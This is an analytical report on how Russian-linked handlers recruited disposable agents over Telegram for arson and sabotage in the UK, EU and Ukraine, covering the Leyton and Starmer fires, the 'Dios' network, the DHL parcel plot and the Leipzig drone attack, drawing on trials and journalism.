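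This makes Pochynok a more fully unwitting recruit than the men at Leyton, who at least knew they were taking part in a crime. His ignorance explains both why he came and why the film failed. Someone who knows nothing about the plan has no reason to refuse, but he also hasn't agreed to it and may leave when the others need him. He was prosecuted despite being innocent. Police arrested him on 19 May 2025, and VP News reported that all three defendants were still in custody when the trial opened in April 2026.

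### Convicting the recruits without the principal

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and prosecutors can prove the agreement without knowing the real name of everyone who made it. Garnham found that Carpiuc had conspired with Lavrynovych and EL, so EL was legally a party to the plot even though the court knew him only by a nickname.

Holden (2026) reports in *Mystery figure paid men to carry out arson attacks* that the prosecutor, Duncan Atkinson, told jurors they did not have to decide who EL was or why he wanted the fires. It also did not matter whether the defendants knew of the link to Starmer. Garnham directed the jury not to speculate about EL. The prosecution had to show that the defendants had agreed to start fires and had been reckless about people's lives. It relied on phone messages, location data and shop camera footage of Lavrynovych buying white spirit, and argued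 that anyone who agrees to set fires in a residential area must recognise the danger to life.

This matters for every case in which the person giving orders is abroad and anonymous. If prosecutors had needed to identify EL or prove his motive, Lavrynovych might have gone free. Instead, the jury convicted him a little over a year after the fires. James Scobie, who defended Lavrynovych, said there was "only one winner" in the case, the person who had used his client. Scobie had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but it is hard to disagree with him, since EL was never charged.

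The gap in the evidence limited what the court could do. Prosecutors brought no charges under the National Security Act, so the jury heard no evidence of a wider plot linked to Moscow. The gap probably affected the sentences too, since a court that does not know why the client ordered a fire would struggle to find a terrorist connection like the one the Leyton judge found. Garnham sentenced Lavrynovych for reckless arson. The guidelines gave a range of two to six years for a single offence of this seriousness, and Garnham went above it because there were three fires. Lavrynovych will spend up to four years and eight months in custody, and Carpiuc up to one year.

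### Who EL was

After the verdict, the police said they had no evidence of a state-backed plot. They never discovered EL's motive or whom he worked for, according to an Associated Press report carried by meadowlakeNOW. But Dominic Murphy, who oversaw the early investigation and retired in March 2026, told the Associated Press that in his assessment EL was "likely to be in Russia" and used methods very similar to those of Russian intelligence services.

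Reporters published their own findings on the day of the verdict. The Financial Times used Telegram archives, cryptocurrency wallets and interviews with Western officials to place EL in Russia, according to The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation*. The BBC identified EL as Evgeny Lyukshin, a 23-year-old whom it described as a Russian diplomat and the son of a senior official, according to The Insider. Lyukshin's father had served at the Russian embassy in Denmark, which fits the EL account's boast of access to NATO documents through a father who had worked in Europe. Lyukshin had not replied to The Insider when it published, and no court has tested the identification.

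Davis is more cautious, although HOPE not hate worked with the BBC. He identifies Lyukshin as the man behind a different account, which was active in Direct Action's chat, and writes that the identity of whoever ran the EL account "may never be revealed". It also isn't clear that Lyukshin was a diplomat in May 2025. Davis's photograph of him standing behind a deputy foreign minister dates from early 2026. In December 2024 he was in the graduating class of a propaganda course that Rybar, a pro-war media outlet, taught at a Moscow university. The Insider also found that his father is registered at a building that houses employees of Russia's foreign intelligence service. That suggests a family connection to the service but doesn't show that anyone there ordered the fires.

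EL's other activities are better evidence of the purpose. According to Davis, he promised money for jihadist violence in England, promoted the anti-Muslim Direct Action network, and offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who would burn an army recruitment office in Ukraine. It is hard to think of a personal conviction that would explain all three. A wish to cause disorder in countries opposed to Russia would explain them easily, but either an intelligence officer or an enthusiastic volunteer could have that wish.

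The Moscow Times analysis reads the fires as a personal warning, since they took place shortly before and during a visit by Starmer and other European leaders to Kyiv. But VP News reported that messages about the Toyota and the Countess Road house, the last target, began seven months earlier. If so, EL had picked his targets long before the visit, though he may still have timed the fires to coincide with it.

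The British government has not publicly said whether it blames Russia. When the Associated Press asked in June 2026, the Home Office condemned the attack and did not answer the question. When Putin was asked that month about a covert war against the West, he replied, "What has been proven?"

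## A recruiter in Russia and fires in four EU countries, 2024

In 2024 someone using the names "Dios" (Spanish for "God") and "Adrian" posted job adverts in Telegram groups for people seeking work in Poland, for Cubans living in Russia and for Latin Americans. Over about four months, Dios told recruits to set fires in Poland, Czechia, Romania and Lithuania. Four public broadcasters, Germany's DW, Lithuania's LRT, Czech Television and Spain's RTVE, later traced the accounts to Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban who teaches salsa in the northern Russian city of Petrozavodsk (DW, *Cuban dance teacher ordered EU sabotage attacks from Russia*, 2026).

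Prosecutors in the London case never charged the person behind EL Money. Romagoza, by contrast, is wanted in Lithuania and Romania and under indictment in the United States. But he lives in Russia and no court has tried him, so the allegation that he was Dios is still unproven.

The reporters interviewed dozens of security officials and people close to the suspects, and used classified court documents, social media posts and leaked data. They counted at least a dozen recruits, according to a summary in UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*. Police have arrested at least nine people connected to the network, and two have received prison sentences of six to eight years, according to EUalive's *Cuban dance instructor recruits random people to carry out acts of terror*.

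### A soldier on his way to Ukraine

One of the two is Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, who was 34 when Dios found him. His family grew coffee in Caicedo, a rural town in western Colombia, and had gone into debt after several poor harvests. Murillo left the Colombian army in 2015 after six years. He then took barista courses, worked occasionally as a bodyguard and helped in the family business.

In early 2024 Murillo decided to enlist in the Ukrainian army, where foreigners at the front can earn a few thousand euros a month. To find out how, he joined a Facebook group for Latin Americans who also wanted to enlist. Dios contacted him there, claimed to belong to a special group and offered him "special tasks" in Europe instead, which Murillo accepted.

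The group was a good place to find recruits because its members were willing to cross an ocean and do dangerous work for money, and some had been soldiers. Presumably few wanted to help Russia, but that did not matter as long as Dios did not say who the tasks were for.

Dios arranged Murillo's flights, accommodation and ground transport, but the two never met. Murillo landed in Bucharest on 28 July 2024 (Hernandez, 2026, *Romania Issues Arrest Warrant for Cuban Accused of Coordinating Russian Sabotage*). Dios sent him a satellite image with a waste-processing plant and an oil well marked on it. According to the broadcasters, he was told to photograph and film the sites and then set them on fire. The next day Murillo recorded the waste plant, two oil wells and a gas regulation station in Ilfov County, which surrounds the capital. Romanian police, with help from the domestic intelligence service,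 arrested him near the waste plant before he had set any fires.

Murillo told investigators that he had never intended to start a fire. He said he had only wanted to get to Europe to travel on to Ukraine, and that he did not know who he was working for. The Romanian courts convicted him of attempted sabotage and sentenced him to six years. The country's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2025.

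His story could be true. Romania borders Ukraine, so a free flight to Bucharest would have taken him most of the way, and he had been planning to enlist before Dios wrote to him. Yet he spent his first full day in Romania photographing the targets instead of heading for the border. He may have done that only to collect some pay before leaving. The photographs show that he was willing to do the first half of the job, but they are weak evidence of whether he would have set a fire. The police prevented any fire by arresting him early, but the judges then had to infer what he would have done next.

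Sending a recruit abroad shifts the financial risk to the recruiter. EL Money could wait for a video before paying Roman Lavrynovych, who already lived in London. Dios had to pay for Murillo's journey before Murillo had done anything, and would have lost the money if Murillo had left to join the Ukrainian army. The recruit takes a different risk, because he arrives in a country where he may know nobody and depends on a stranger for a place to stay and perhaps a ticket home.

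There was also less time to escalate in stages. Lavrynovych had started with months of small jobs, whereas Murillo got reconnaissance and arson as one assignment on one trip. Taking photographs was still an easy first step, but Dios paid for the trip before he could see whether Murillo would do even that.

### The tasks in four countries

The last known attack was on 22 September 2024. Counting back four months from then puts the start of the campaign in late May.

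| Place and target | Date in 2024 | Who was sent | Result | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: building-materials warehouses | Unclear | Unclear | Fires or attempted fires | Unclear |
| Czechia: a bus depot | Unclear | A Colombian man | Buses burned | Probably the longer of the two prison sentences |
| Romania: waste plant, oil wells and gas station near Bucharest | 28–29 July | Murillo | Photographs, but no fire | Six years in prison |
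| Lithuania: TVC Solutions in Šiauliai, first attempt | 17 September | A Spaniard and a Spanish-Colombian dual national | Abandoned | Arrested in Riga, now on trial |
| Lithuania: TVC Solutions, second attempt | 22 September | Members of the same group, prosecutors allege | Failed | Six alleged members of the group on trial |

The Czech fire is the clearest success. Romagoza had recruited the Colombian who set it, according to Teraz.sk's *Podpaľača z Kolumbie naverboval kubánsky učiteľ tanca v Rusku* (2026), which places the case in Prague's public transport system. Fakti.bg reports that Lithuanian police also list a post office and a cinema among the Czech targets. The attacks in Romania and Lithuania all failed.

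EUalive suggests that even a foiled attack serves Moscow, because its discovery shows that Russia can reach into European cities. This is partly right, since arrests also make news. But if successful and failed arson attempts both count as successes, no outcome could show that the method had failed. Arresting a recruit before he lights anything also wastes the money someone spent on his plane ticket and gives investigators a phone to examine.

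TVC Solutions makes mobile stations that the Ukrainian armed forces use to analyse the radio spectrum. The equipment at risk in September 2024 was worth up to €1.5 million, according to LRT (2026). In the first attempt, two men brought incendiary materials to the site at night. Police told Euromaidan Press, in *Russia-linked sabotage group tried to burn Lithuanian defense tech bound for Ukraine*, that the men ran away when passers-by startled them. Officers later caught both men in Riga, and Latvia handed them over. The second attempt came five nights after the first, which suggests that whoever gave the orders cared about this particular target and had other people available.

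In January 2026 Lithuanian prosecutors charged the two men and four others, who are citizens of Colombia, Cuba, Russia and Belarus. LRT reported at the time that the charges were participating in a terrorist group, attempting a terrorist act and financing terrorism. According to razomua.media's *Arson in Siauliai*, investigators say some of the six worked as intermediaries or financiers. All six deny guilt.

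The evidence that the Šiauliai attempts belong to the Dios network is fairly good. Lithuanian police said in January that the coordinators were Colombian and Cuban citizens living in Russia, who had also attempted arson in Poland, Romania and Czechia. According to Paclíková's *Reportéři ČT mapovali útoky ruských „telegramových agentů“ v Evropě* for Czech Television, Czech prosecutors have since connected the bus arson in their country to the Lithuanian and Romanian cases. They have also put Romagoza on an international wanted list. The broadcasters reached the same conclusion, but they had spoken to security officials and seen court files, so their findings are not fully independent of the prosecutors'.

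A detective in any one of the four countries would have had trouble connecting the cases, which is the danger RUSI described. Building supplies in Poland, a Czech cinema and a Romanian oil well have little in common, and the people sent to attack them had no obvious tie to Russia. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, now coordinates a joint team examining the group's activities in several countries.

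### What Dios could do alone and what he needed from others

Much of the work required only a phone and knowledge of Russian and Spanish. Dios advertised in both languages, asked applicants for a CV and a copy of their passport, arranged their travel and told them where to go. The same adverts could reach a Colombian at home and a Cuban in Russia. Recruits handled most of the border crossings that would have slowed down an officer carrying out the attacks in person.

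If Dios was Romagoza, his background also helped. US prosecutors describe Romagoza as an influential member of the Cuban diaspora in Russia. He could write to Latin Americans as one of them, and a message in Cuban Spanish would give them less reason to suspect Russian intelligence. That may be why most of the recruits were Latin American. Requena (2026) writes in *De Telegram al sabotaje* that disposable agents can come from any country. Police who watched only Russian speakers would have missed Murillo, for example.

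The money almost certainly came from someone other than Romagoza. One advert promised $1,500 plus a bonus for each completed operation. The Lithuanian defendants got between 5,000 and 10,000 euros, according to an automated news summary on Ground News that attributes the figure to the prosecutor Artūras Urbelis. Flights and hotels were an additional expense. Leaked data suggest that Romagoza was under financial pressure in 2023, so the dance teacher could hardly have paid for a dozen saboteurs a year later.

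He probably also needed help choosing some of the targets. Anyone can find a bus depot or a waste plant on a map, but TVC Solutions is a specialised supplier in a Lithuanian provincial city, which suggests that whoever picked it keeps track of where Ukraine's army gets its equipment. A determined amateur could perhaps have found the company online, so the choice of target is weaker evidence of a professional service than the money is.

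Dios was not the only recruiter. Lithuanian police speak of a group of organisers in Russia, and US prosecutors have charged four other people alongside Romagoza. Meduza's *U.S. uncovers network that plotted assassinations of Russian ‘dissidents’ in Washington* (2026) summarises the allegations. In 2025, Yuri Khrameev, a retired colonel in the Russian security services, and his son Kirill allegedly paid an American living in Lithuania $200 to watch a critic of the Russian government near Vilnius, then offered the American about $25,000 to kill the critic. When he refused, the elder Khrameev suggested sabotage instead.

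This is staged escalation with a very large second step, which the recruit refused. Khrameev had already found someone willing to do one paid job, and he kept the conversation going to find out what else the recruit would do. A recruiter may still see someone who refuses to commit murder as useful for arson.

Romagoza's most important advantage was that nobody in Europe could arrest him. He married a Russian woman in 2022 and later became a Russian citizen, which makes extradition even less likely. In April 2026, after the Lithuanian authorities had named him, his studio posted another video of him teaching. EUalive reports that he also joined new Facebook groups for Latin Americans looking for work in Poland. Any reasonably wealthy criminal could have given him money and a list of targets, but only a government could refuse to hand him over. His recruits had no such protection, and he kept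 looking for more after nine people were arrested.

### The evidence for Russian intelligence

The courts have established much less about the network than the headlines suggest. The Romanian judgment establishes that Murillo attempted sabotage, but his conviction does not by itself show who his client was, and he says he did not know. On 2 November 2026 a Romanian appeal court ordered Romagoza's arrest at the request of prosecutors, who accuse him of paying Murillo to find targets and prepare to destroy them. The order allows the authorities to detain him for 30 days if they catch him, but it is not a finding of guilt.

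Police and prosecutors go further and link the network to the GRU. Saulius Briginas, deputy head of Lithuania's criminal police, said the orders came from people in Russia "who are connected with Russia's GRU", quoted in Reuters' *Russia was behind attempted 2024 arson attack, Lithuania says* (2026). Polish and Romanian authorities also attribute some of the network's operations to the GRU, according to Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026). "Connected with" could describe anyone from a salaried officer to someone doing occasional paid work.

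The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2026), made public the day after the broadcasters published, names the two Khrameevs and Romagoza as high-ranking members of the network. It identifies Kirill Khrameev as an officer of the FSB, not the GRU. Romagoza is charged with conspiring to finance terrorism, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. He is not among the three defendants also charged over the murder plots.

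American prosecutors also say Romagoza coordinated operations in Lithuania and Czechia, which are probably the same attacks that Lithuania blames on the GRU. A switch from the GRU in 2024 to the FSB later therefore does not easily explain the difference between the two accounts. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the indictment attributes the network to Russian intelligence in general and links only one defendant to the FSB by name. The two services might have shared him, or one government might have the wrong agency. The FSB's reported reliance on diaspora communities would fit a Cuban hiring through Cuban groups, but this is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

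The journalists' main contribution was to find Romagoza and reconstruct how he worked. They did not find out when or how he began working for Russian services. He may have started as a recruit himself, perhaps when he needed money in 2023, and later moved up to hiring others. That would support Riehle's case against the word "disposable". The word would fit Romagoza poorly anyway, since he presumably knows who paid for the flights.

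Cuba's government denies any institutional role, and its deputy foreign minister, Josefina Vidal, called the American case a veiled accusation against Havana. The court in Šiauliai may rule on the GRU's part in the two Lithuanian attempts. But the judges are hearing the case behind closed doors to protect official and commercial secrets, so much of the evidence may never become public.

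## Harder attacks on parcels, a railway and an airport, 2024 to 2026

Most of the recruits who set fires in London, or whom Dios sent across Europe, had one job in one place. An operation with many steps is harder to run from a distance, because the handler has to get several people to the right places in the right order, and some steps may take skill. Prosecutors believe the GRU ran such an operation in July 2024 with four parcels posted in Lithuania.

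On 19 July a man in Vilnius sent four parcels containing incendiary devices, two to Britain through the courier DHL and two to Poland through another courier, DPD. The first caught fire at Leipzig/Halle airport early the next morning, shortly before workers were due to load it onto a cargo plane. The second burned in a lorry near Warsaw on 21 July and the third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham on 22 July. The fourth failed to ignite, and Polish officers seized it intact. Investigators from five countries have since identified 22 suspects, according to Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026).

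Polish prosecutors put the damage at 2.9 million zloty, about €690,000, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges five over plot to send explosive courier packages* (2026). The single warehouse fire in Leyton cost more, but the parcels were more alarming because of the risk to aircraft. Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, said the Leipzig parcel burned on the ground only by chance. A senior DHL manager told the Vilnius court that the company had been lucky because the plane was late, according to LRT's *Топ-менеджер DHL в деле о самовозгорающихся посылках* (2026).

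### How the organisers divided the work

Lithuanian prosecutors described the method in a statement that the State Security Department (VSD) also published. The organisers split the operation into separate jobs, such as moving the parcels, hiding them and activating the devices. They gave each job to different people, who mostly had no connection to one another. Many of the recruits were socially vulnerable, and the organisers found them through acquaintances and on Telegram.

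Journalists from Poland, the Baltic states and the Russian exile outlet The Insider have published much fuller accounts. *Revealed* (Weiss and Kopaleishvili, 2025) traces the route and the people along it, and *Crossing NATO Lines* (Flis, Gielewska and colleagues) covers the same events with some differences. Both rely heavily on unnamed officials and suspects' relatives, and no court has yet ruled on their findings. Both accounts describe two groups that worked in quite different ways.

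The first group moved a parcel as a favour. Someone sent it on 24 June 2024 from Narva, an Estonian town on the Russian border, to Riga. Vasily Kovacs, a Ukrainian in his sixties who lived in Latvia, collected it and drove it to Vilnius at the request of Andrei Baburov, a St Petersburg businessman and the godfather of Kovacs's son. Baburov says he was passing on a request from his former submarine commander, who supposedly wanted to get harmless goods to relatives. The commander died in early 2025.

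The second group took orders on Telegram from an account called Jarik Deppa. The journalists identified its user as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian with a record of smuggling. His recruits picked up the parcel in Vilnius, divided it into four parts and sent them on. Flis and colleagues report that such jobs paid from several hundred to several thousand dollars.

| Person | Alleged part | What he knew, by his own or others' account | Position in 2026 |
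|---|---|---|---|
| Eldar Salmanov | Helped send the first parcel from Narva | His partner says an acquaintance from Russia asked him to | On trial in Vilnius |
| Vasily Kovacs | Drove the parcel from Riga to Vilnius | Says he did not know what was in it | On trial in Vilnius |
| Vyacheslav Chebanenko | Prepared the four parcels for the first attempt | That they were dangerous, if the journalists are right | Indicted in Warsaw |
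| Vladyslav Barkov | Moved the parcel between Vilnius and Kaunas | Unclear | Indicted in Warsaw |
| Vladyslav Derkavets | Prepared the four parcels for the second attempt | That they were dangerous, if the journalists are right | Indicted in Warsaw |
| Aleksandr Šuranovas | Posted the four parcels under a false name | Denies the charges | On trial in Vilnius |
| Yaroslav Mikhailov | Gave the orders on Telegram | Presumably most of the plan | Wanted; last reported in Azerbaijan |

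Polish prosecutors give only first names and initials, so the full names of the Warsaw defendants come from the journalists. The official charges match the journalists' account in at least one case. A Reuters report in ThePrint says prosecutors accuse "Vladyslav B." of receiving, securing and moving packages between Vilnius and Kaunas.

### What the couriers say they knew

Kovacs testified in May 2026 that he was not paid to carry the parcel and did not know what was inside. He said he left it at an agreed spot in Vilnius and it disappeared. According to The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* (2026), he also said that he knew only one of the other four defendants. The organisers kept the groups apart, so this would be true whether or not he was guilty.

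His account is plausible for the first trip, but the journalists say he made the same journey again three weeks later, with a parcel that was supposed to have already reached its owners. A relative told them that Kovacs was suspicious the second time and at first refused. Latvian police also found a pistol in his home with its serial number filed off, and he says he doesn't know where it came from. None of this shows that he knew about the devices. Someone who wonders why a parcel needs so many couriers may well suspect smuggling without thinking of arson.

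Another defendant, Daniil Jencius, told the court he had not known he was serving the aims of a terrorist group, according to Vakarų ekspresas' *Kaltinamasis padegamųjų DHL siuntų byloje* (2026). His denial is narrower than Kovacs's because it leaves open whether he knew the job was illegal.

Dividing the work made more of the jobs look innocent. Petro Pochynok, the unwitting helper in the London car fire, wanted no part in it once he saw what was happening. A driver who takes a box from Riga to Vilnius is home long before anything burns, so he may never see a reason to back out. He is also cheap. If Kovacs is telling the truth, nobody had to pay him, because he trusted the man who asked. The Leyton handler benefited from friendships in the same way.

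### One wrong turn and a three-week delay

The first attempt failed on 28 June because Šuranovas couldn't find the rented flat in a new apartment complex in Vilnius where he was supposed to collect the four parcels. Mikhailov had to send Chebanenko back to make the devices safe, which averted casualties among the residents, according to LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU’s parcel bomb plot* (2025).

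The goods then went to Kaunas and on to Moldova, by a route nobody has fully explained. A tourist coach brought them back to Riga on 12 July. Baburov could not reach Kovacs, who had apparently had a motorcycle accident. He turned instead to Aleksandr Katser, a former submariner in his seventies, and persuaded him with photographs from their navy days. Katser's stepson collected the parcel from the bus station. By 17 July Kovacs was available again and drove it to Vilnius, and two days later Šuranovas found the right address.

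An operation that relies on a long chain of unreliable recruits can still succeed if the coordinator can retry the steps that fail. As an invented example, suppose an operation has ten steps and each recruit succeeds 90% of the time. All ten steps then succeed only about 35% of the time. If the coordinator can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole operation about 90% of the time. This helps explain why losing a courier delayed the parcel plot but didn't end it. The goods could wait in Kaunas while Mikhailov found someone else.

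Each retry, though, means more journeys, more messages and sometimes another person for the police to find. Katser and his stepson would not have been involved if Šuranovas had found the flat. Splitting the work limits what any one recruit can tell investigators, but it also gives investigators more recruits to question, and this case has 22 suspects, a large number for four parcels.

Once Šuranovas had posted the parcels, their progress depended on the courier companies' timetables, and nobody could correct a mistake. Polish prosecutors say the group had sent two test shipments from Warsaw to the United States and Canada to learn about routes and delivery times, and investigators found two more in Amsterdam. Three of the four parcels started fires at depots, which may have been the aim. If the group wanted a fire on a plane, the planners misjudged the timing or were unlucky. The prosecutors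 say the group wanted to destabilise logistics and aviation and to influence opinion about the war in Ukraine, which could fit either aim.

### The trials so far

The Vilnius trial opened on 17 April 2026, according to Blackburn's *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia* (2026). The five defendants are Šuranovas, Kovacs, Salmanov, Jencius and Kovacs's nephew Vadim Borsuk. Their charges include taking part in an organised terrorist group, which carries a sentence of five years to life. In September the judges watched recordings, including one of a forklift truck carrying a burning shipment out of a warehouse, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). By 14 October they had moved on to the case file and the defendants' earlier interviews. All five deny guilt, according to Lrytas' *Vilniaus apygardos teisme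 pradėta garsinti DHL padegamųjų siuntų bylos medžiagą* (2026).

Prosecutors in Warsaw indicted four Ukrainians and a Russian in January 2026, and the five face up to life in prison, according to *Sprawa paczek z mechanizmami samozapłonu* (2026) by the Polish security service, ABW. British police arrested a 38-year-old Romanian in 2025 on suspicion of assisting a foreign intelligence service and then released him, but he was still under investigation in March 2026, according to Bro Radio's *Russian intelligence suspected after Birmingham targeted in self-igniting parcel attacks*.

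Lithuanian officials describe the Vilnius defendants as perpetrators and intermediaries, and say the GRU organised the attacks from Russia. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov has dismissed the allegation as possible fake news or "blind Russophobia". Flis and colleagues name two GRU officers whom other journalists have linked to the plot, but neither is in custody.

A later case in Germany suggests how hard it can be to convict people who only post parcels. Prosecutors accused three Ukrainians of sending two test parcels to Ukraine in March 2025, on orders from Russian intelligence passed through intermediaries in occupied Mariupol. Incendiary parcels were to follow, but the authorities arrested the men first. On 18 August 2026 a court in Stuttgart sentenced one of them to a year and three months and acquitted the other two, according to Pressorg24's *В Германии суд приговорил украинца к наказанию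 за диверсии с посылками*. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports that the court accepted that the organisers had used the shipments to scout for future sabotage. But the organisers' purpose doesn't prove what each sender knew, and posting an ordinary parcel is not a crime.

### The explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin railway

An explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin in mid-November 2025. Poland's national prosecutors drew up charges against two Ukrainian citizens, Oleksandr K. and Yevhenii I., accusing them of terrorist sabotage on 15 and 16 November on behalf of Russian intelligence (Prokuratura Krajowa, *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej*, 2025). The prosecutors say the damage created an immediate danger of a disaster.

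The two men fled to Belarus immediately afterwards, and Interpol published wanted notices for them. One reportedly had older ties to Russian intelligence, which would set him apart from someone who had just answered an advert but wouldn't by itself make him a trained or trusted agent. Šuranovas had also already worked for his employers when he got lost in Vilnius. According to LRT's account of the parcel plot, he had supplied incendiary devices to the teenager who set fire to an IKEA store there in May 2024.

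The escape is better evidence of how much the two men mattered. Dios's recruits tended to be arrested, whereas these two left the country before prosecutors charged them. Someone may have planned their route because their arrest would have been damaging. Or they may simply have headed for the nearest border that Polish police could not cross, which would have required no help.

Prokuratura Krajowa reports that prosecutors charged a third man, Volodymyr B., with helping the attackers scout the ground and prepare further actions. Prosecutors presented the charge to him but had only drawn up charges against the other two, which suggests that he was within reach. So even if the men who attacked the line were experienced, they seem to have relied on a more ordinary local helper who stayed behind.

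### The drones at Leipzig/Halle airport

Leipzig/Halle is also a base for Ukrainian Antonov cargo planes that carry military supplies. In early August 2026 someone flew a drone fitted with a detonator up to one of these planes. The attackers had planned to use three drones, but two broke up on take-off, according to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026), which summarises reporting by Welt am Sonntag. Investigators believe only a faulty detonator prevented an explosion.

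On 1 September the German government formally blamed Russia for the attack. The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026) quotes the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, as saying that the attack had required "a high level of technical expertise and considerable organizational effort", but also as calling the people involved "low-level agents". These remarks are easier to reconcile if we consider the two suspects separately.

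Oleg L. allegedly handled the logistics and instructed the other man. German security agencies believe he is a GRU officer. He flew into Berlin in late July, drove towards Leipzig in a rented car, and left Germany two days before the attack. The agencies already knew of his possible GRU ties when he arrived but did not put him under surveillance. This was a missed opportunity, though they could not have known from those ties what he had come to do.

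Andrei K. looks much more like a disposable agent. Investigators found his DNA at the scene, including on an antenna used to control the drones, and matched it to police records in Finland and Lithuania. According to The Insider, Finnish police had once suspected him of theft, and he is a suspect in a 2024 fire at a hardware store in Łódź, Poland. He had entered Germany on an Italian tourist visa. Reports differ on both men's nationalities, and neither has stood trial.

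The Łódź fire may connect the airport attack to the parcels. Journalists who reconstructed the parcel plot reported that an alleged courier, Derkavets, was suspected of taking part in an arson at a home improvement store in Łódź in July 2024. That may well be the same fire. The German newspaper Bild also reported that a DNA trace from the airport investigation matched one from the 2024 DHL fire in Leipzig, but did not say whose DNA it was. If the reports are right, Andrei K. went from theft to arson to an attack on an aircraft, much as Riehle would expect of a recruit whom Russian officers thought worth developing.

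Russia's embassy in Berlin called the incident a "hastily concocted provocation". Investigators doubt they will ever bring the suspects to court, since Oleg L. is probably in Russia. The evidence for his GRU rank therefore comes from security agencies' assessment and files leaked to newspapers.

### Whether hard jobs go to trusted people

Telegram recruits and old friends doing favours did nearly all of the physical work in the parcel plot, even though it took more steps than the airport attack is known to have taken and crossed far more borders. This counts against the natural conclusion that Russian services use strangers for simple arson and go back to trusted people when a job is hard.

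The number of steps in a job is a poor measure of its difficulty. Dividing a long job among many people makes each part easier, as long as a delay in one part doesn't ruin the others. It doesn't help much when a single step takes skill or when several people have to act at the same moment. Driving from Riga to Vilnius took no special ability, and if one driver was unavailable, another could go the next day. Flying a drone to a particular aircraft at a guarded airport is hard for anyone without practice, and a second attempt may be impossible once the guards have noticed the first.

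The parcel attacks also needed someone with the skill to make the devices. Nobody has publicly identified that person, and reporters could not establish whether the explosives were already in the parcel when it left Narva. Whoever made the devices could work out of reach while couriers carried them. The Leipzig attack required some expertise at the airport itself, which may be why a suspected GRU officer travelled to Germany. He still left before the attack, and the man with the criminal record stayed to carry it out.

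These cases better fit a narrower version of the claim, that hard jobs bring trusted people into a few roles, usually planning and instruction, while the people most likely to be caught remain replaceable. Mikhailov was hardly a career officer, and Flis and colleagues call him a kind of middle manager on contract to the GRU. But Moscow apparently did not regard him as disposable. According to United24 Media's *Western intelligence faces off with Moscow*, which relays a Washington Post report of November 2025, the heads of Russia's three main intelligence agencies personally pressed Azerbaijan to send him back. They may have valued his work or feared what he could tell Western investigators.

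Russia also tried to recover Aleksandr Bezrukavy, the Russian among the Warsaw defendants. Flis and colleagues link him to the test shipments. Polskie Radio reports that Russian services presented him as a drug trafficker and asked for his extradition, which Poland refused. There is no sign that Russia made a similar effort for Chebanenko or Derkavets, who allegedly handled the live devices. Russia seems to have cared more about how much a recruit knew than about how much risk he took.

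A separate Polish case offers some evidence that services turn to people they already know. In July 2026 a court in Sosnowiec convicted a Russian activist, Igor R., of spying for the FSB and taking part in a parcel bomb plot, as The Moscow Times' *Polish Court Jails Russian Activist and Wife for Spying for FSB* (2026) reports. The court sentenced him to seven years in prison. He had been informing on Russian opposition activists in 2022, two years before he allegedly helped three others send the parcel, according to InternetUA's *Суд у Польщі виніс вирок подружжю росіян за шпигунство для ФСБ* (2026). The plot failed despite the use of a known informant, because the parcel was found at a courier warehouse, probably by staff, before it could do any harm.

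The later attacks also came after the arrests that followed the parcel plot, so it is hard to separate the effect of a job's difficulty from the effect of lessons learned from those arrests. A service that had seen investigators identify 22 people might well choose a smaller team next time, however hard the job was. There is no good way to tell which mattered more, because there are only a handful of known cases, all discovered because something went wrong or left evidence behind.

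## People recruited by phone for attacks inside Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said in November 2026 that Russian services had recruited 365 minors inside Ukraine since the start of 2024, 26.4% of all their recruits there. That implies roughly 1,380 recruits in all, about eight times as many people as the ICCT researchers examined across Europe. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) relays the figures the SBU gave to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. Handlers use the minors mostly for arson, but also to make and plant bombs.

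Ukrainian prosecutors give a much smaller number. They have charged 45 minors as Russian recruits since the full-scale invasion began. Courts have convicted 23 and are still trying the other 22. Yet in February 2026 the same office said that 240 minors were involved in crimes with a possible Russian link and that 102 had been detained, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian teens are committing acts of betrayal. How should they be judged?* Much of the gap probably exists because it is easier to suspect that a Russian officer is behind a Telegram account than to prove it. Children under 14 are also too young to prosecute. The SBU's total is best read as one side's count of suspected recruits.

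The National Police count bombings and similar attacks separately. By early June 2026 they had recorded 22 terrorist acts that year, solved 18 and detained 24 people, six of them aged 16 or 17, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Чверть затриманих - підлітки* (2026). Andriy Nebytov, deputy head of the police, said that the attackers in 82% of the solved cases had been recruited through Telegram. That figure may be a mistake, because no whole number of cases out of 18 rounds to 82%, but 82% is the share of attacks solved (18 of 22).

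Court verdicts are better evidence of Telegram's role. Vot Tak, a Russian-language outlet based in Poland, reviewed Ukrainian convictions from the first five months of 2026. Judges named Telegram as the place of recruitment in 19 of 25 sabotage cases and 14 of 22 terrorism cases, or 70% overall, according to LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026).

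### Small payments and weak proof

Prosecutors say that one evening in September 2024, 15-year-old Vitalii and some friends set fire to railway signalling cabinets in the Chernihiv region of northern Ukraine. They filmed the flames and put them out with water they had brought. They sent the video to another boy, who forwarded it to a man calling himself Sania, and Vitalii got the equivalent of $23.

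Sania had demanded footage that recorded the time and place, which made it harder to pass off an old fire as a new one. But the footage did not show how long the fire burned, so the boys could send convincing proof of a job they had only partly done. They may have wanted to limit the damage or just to avoid attention.

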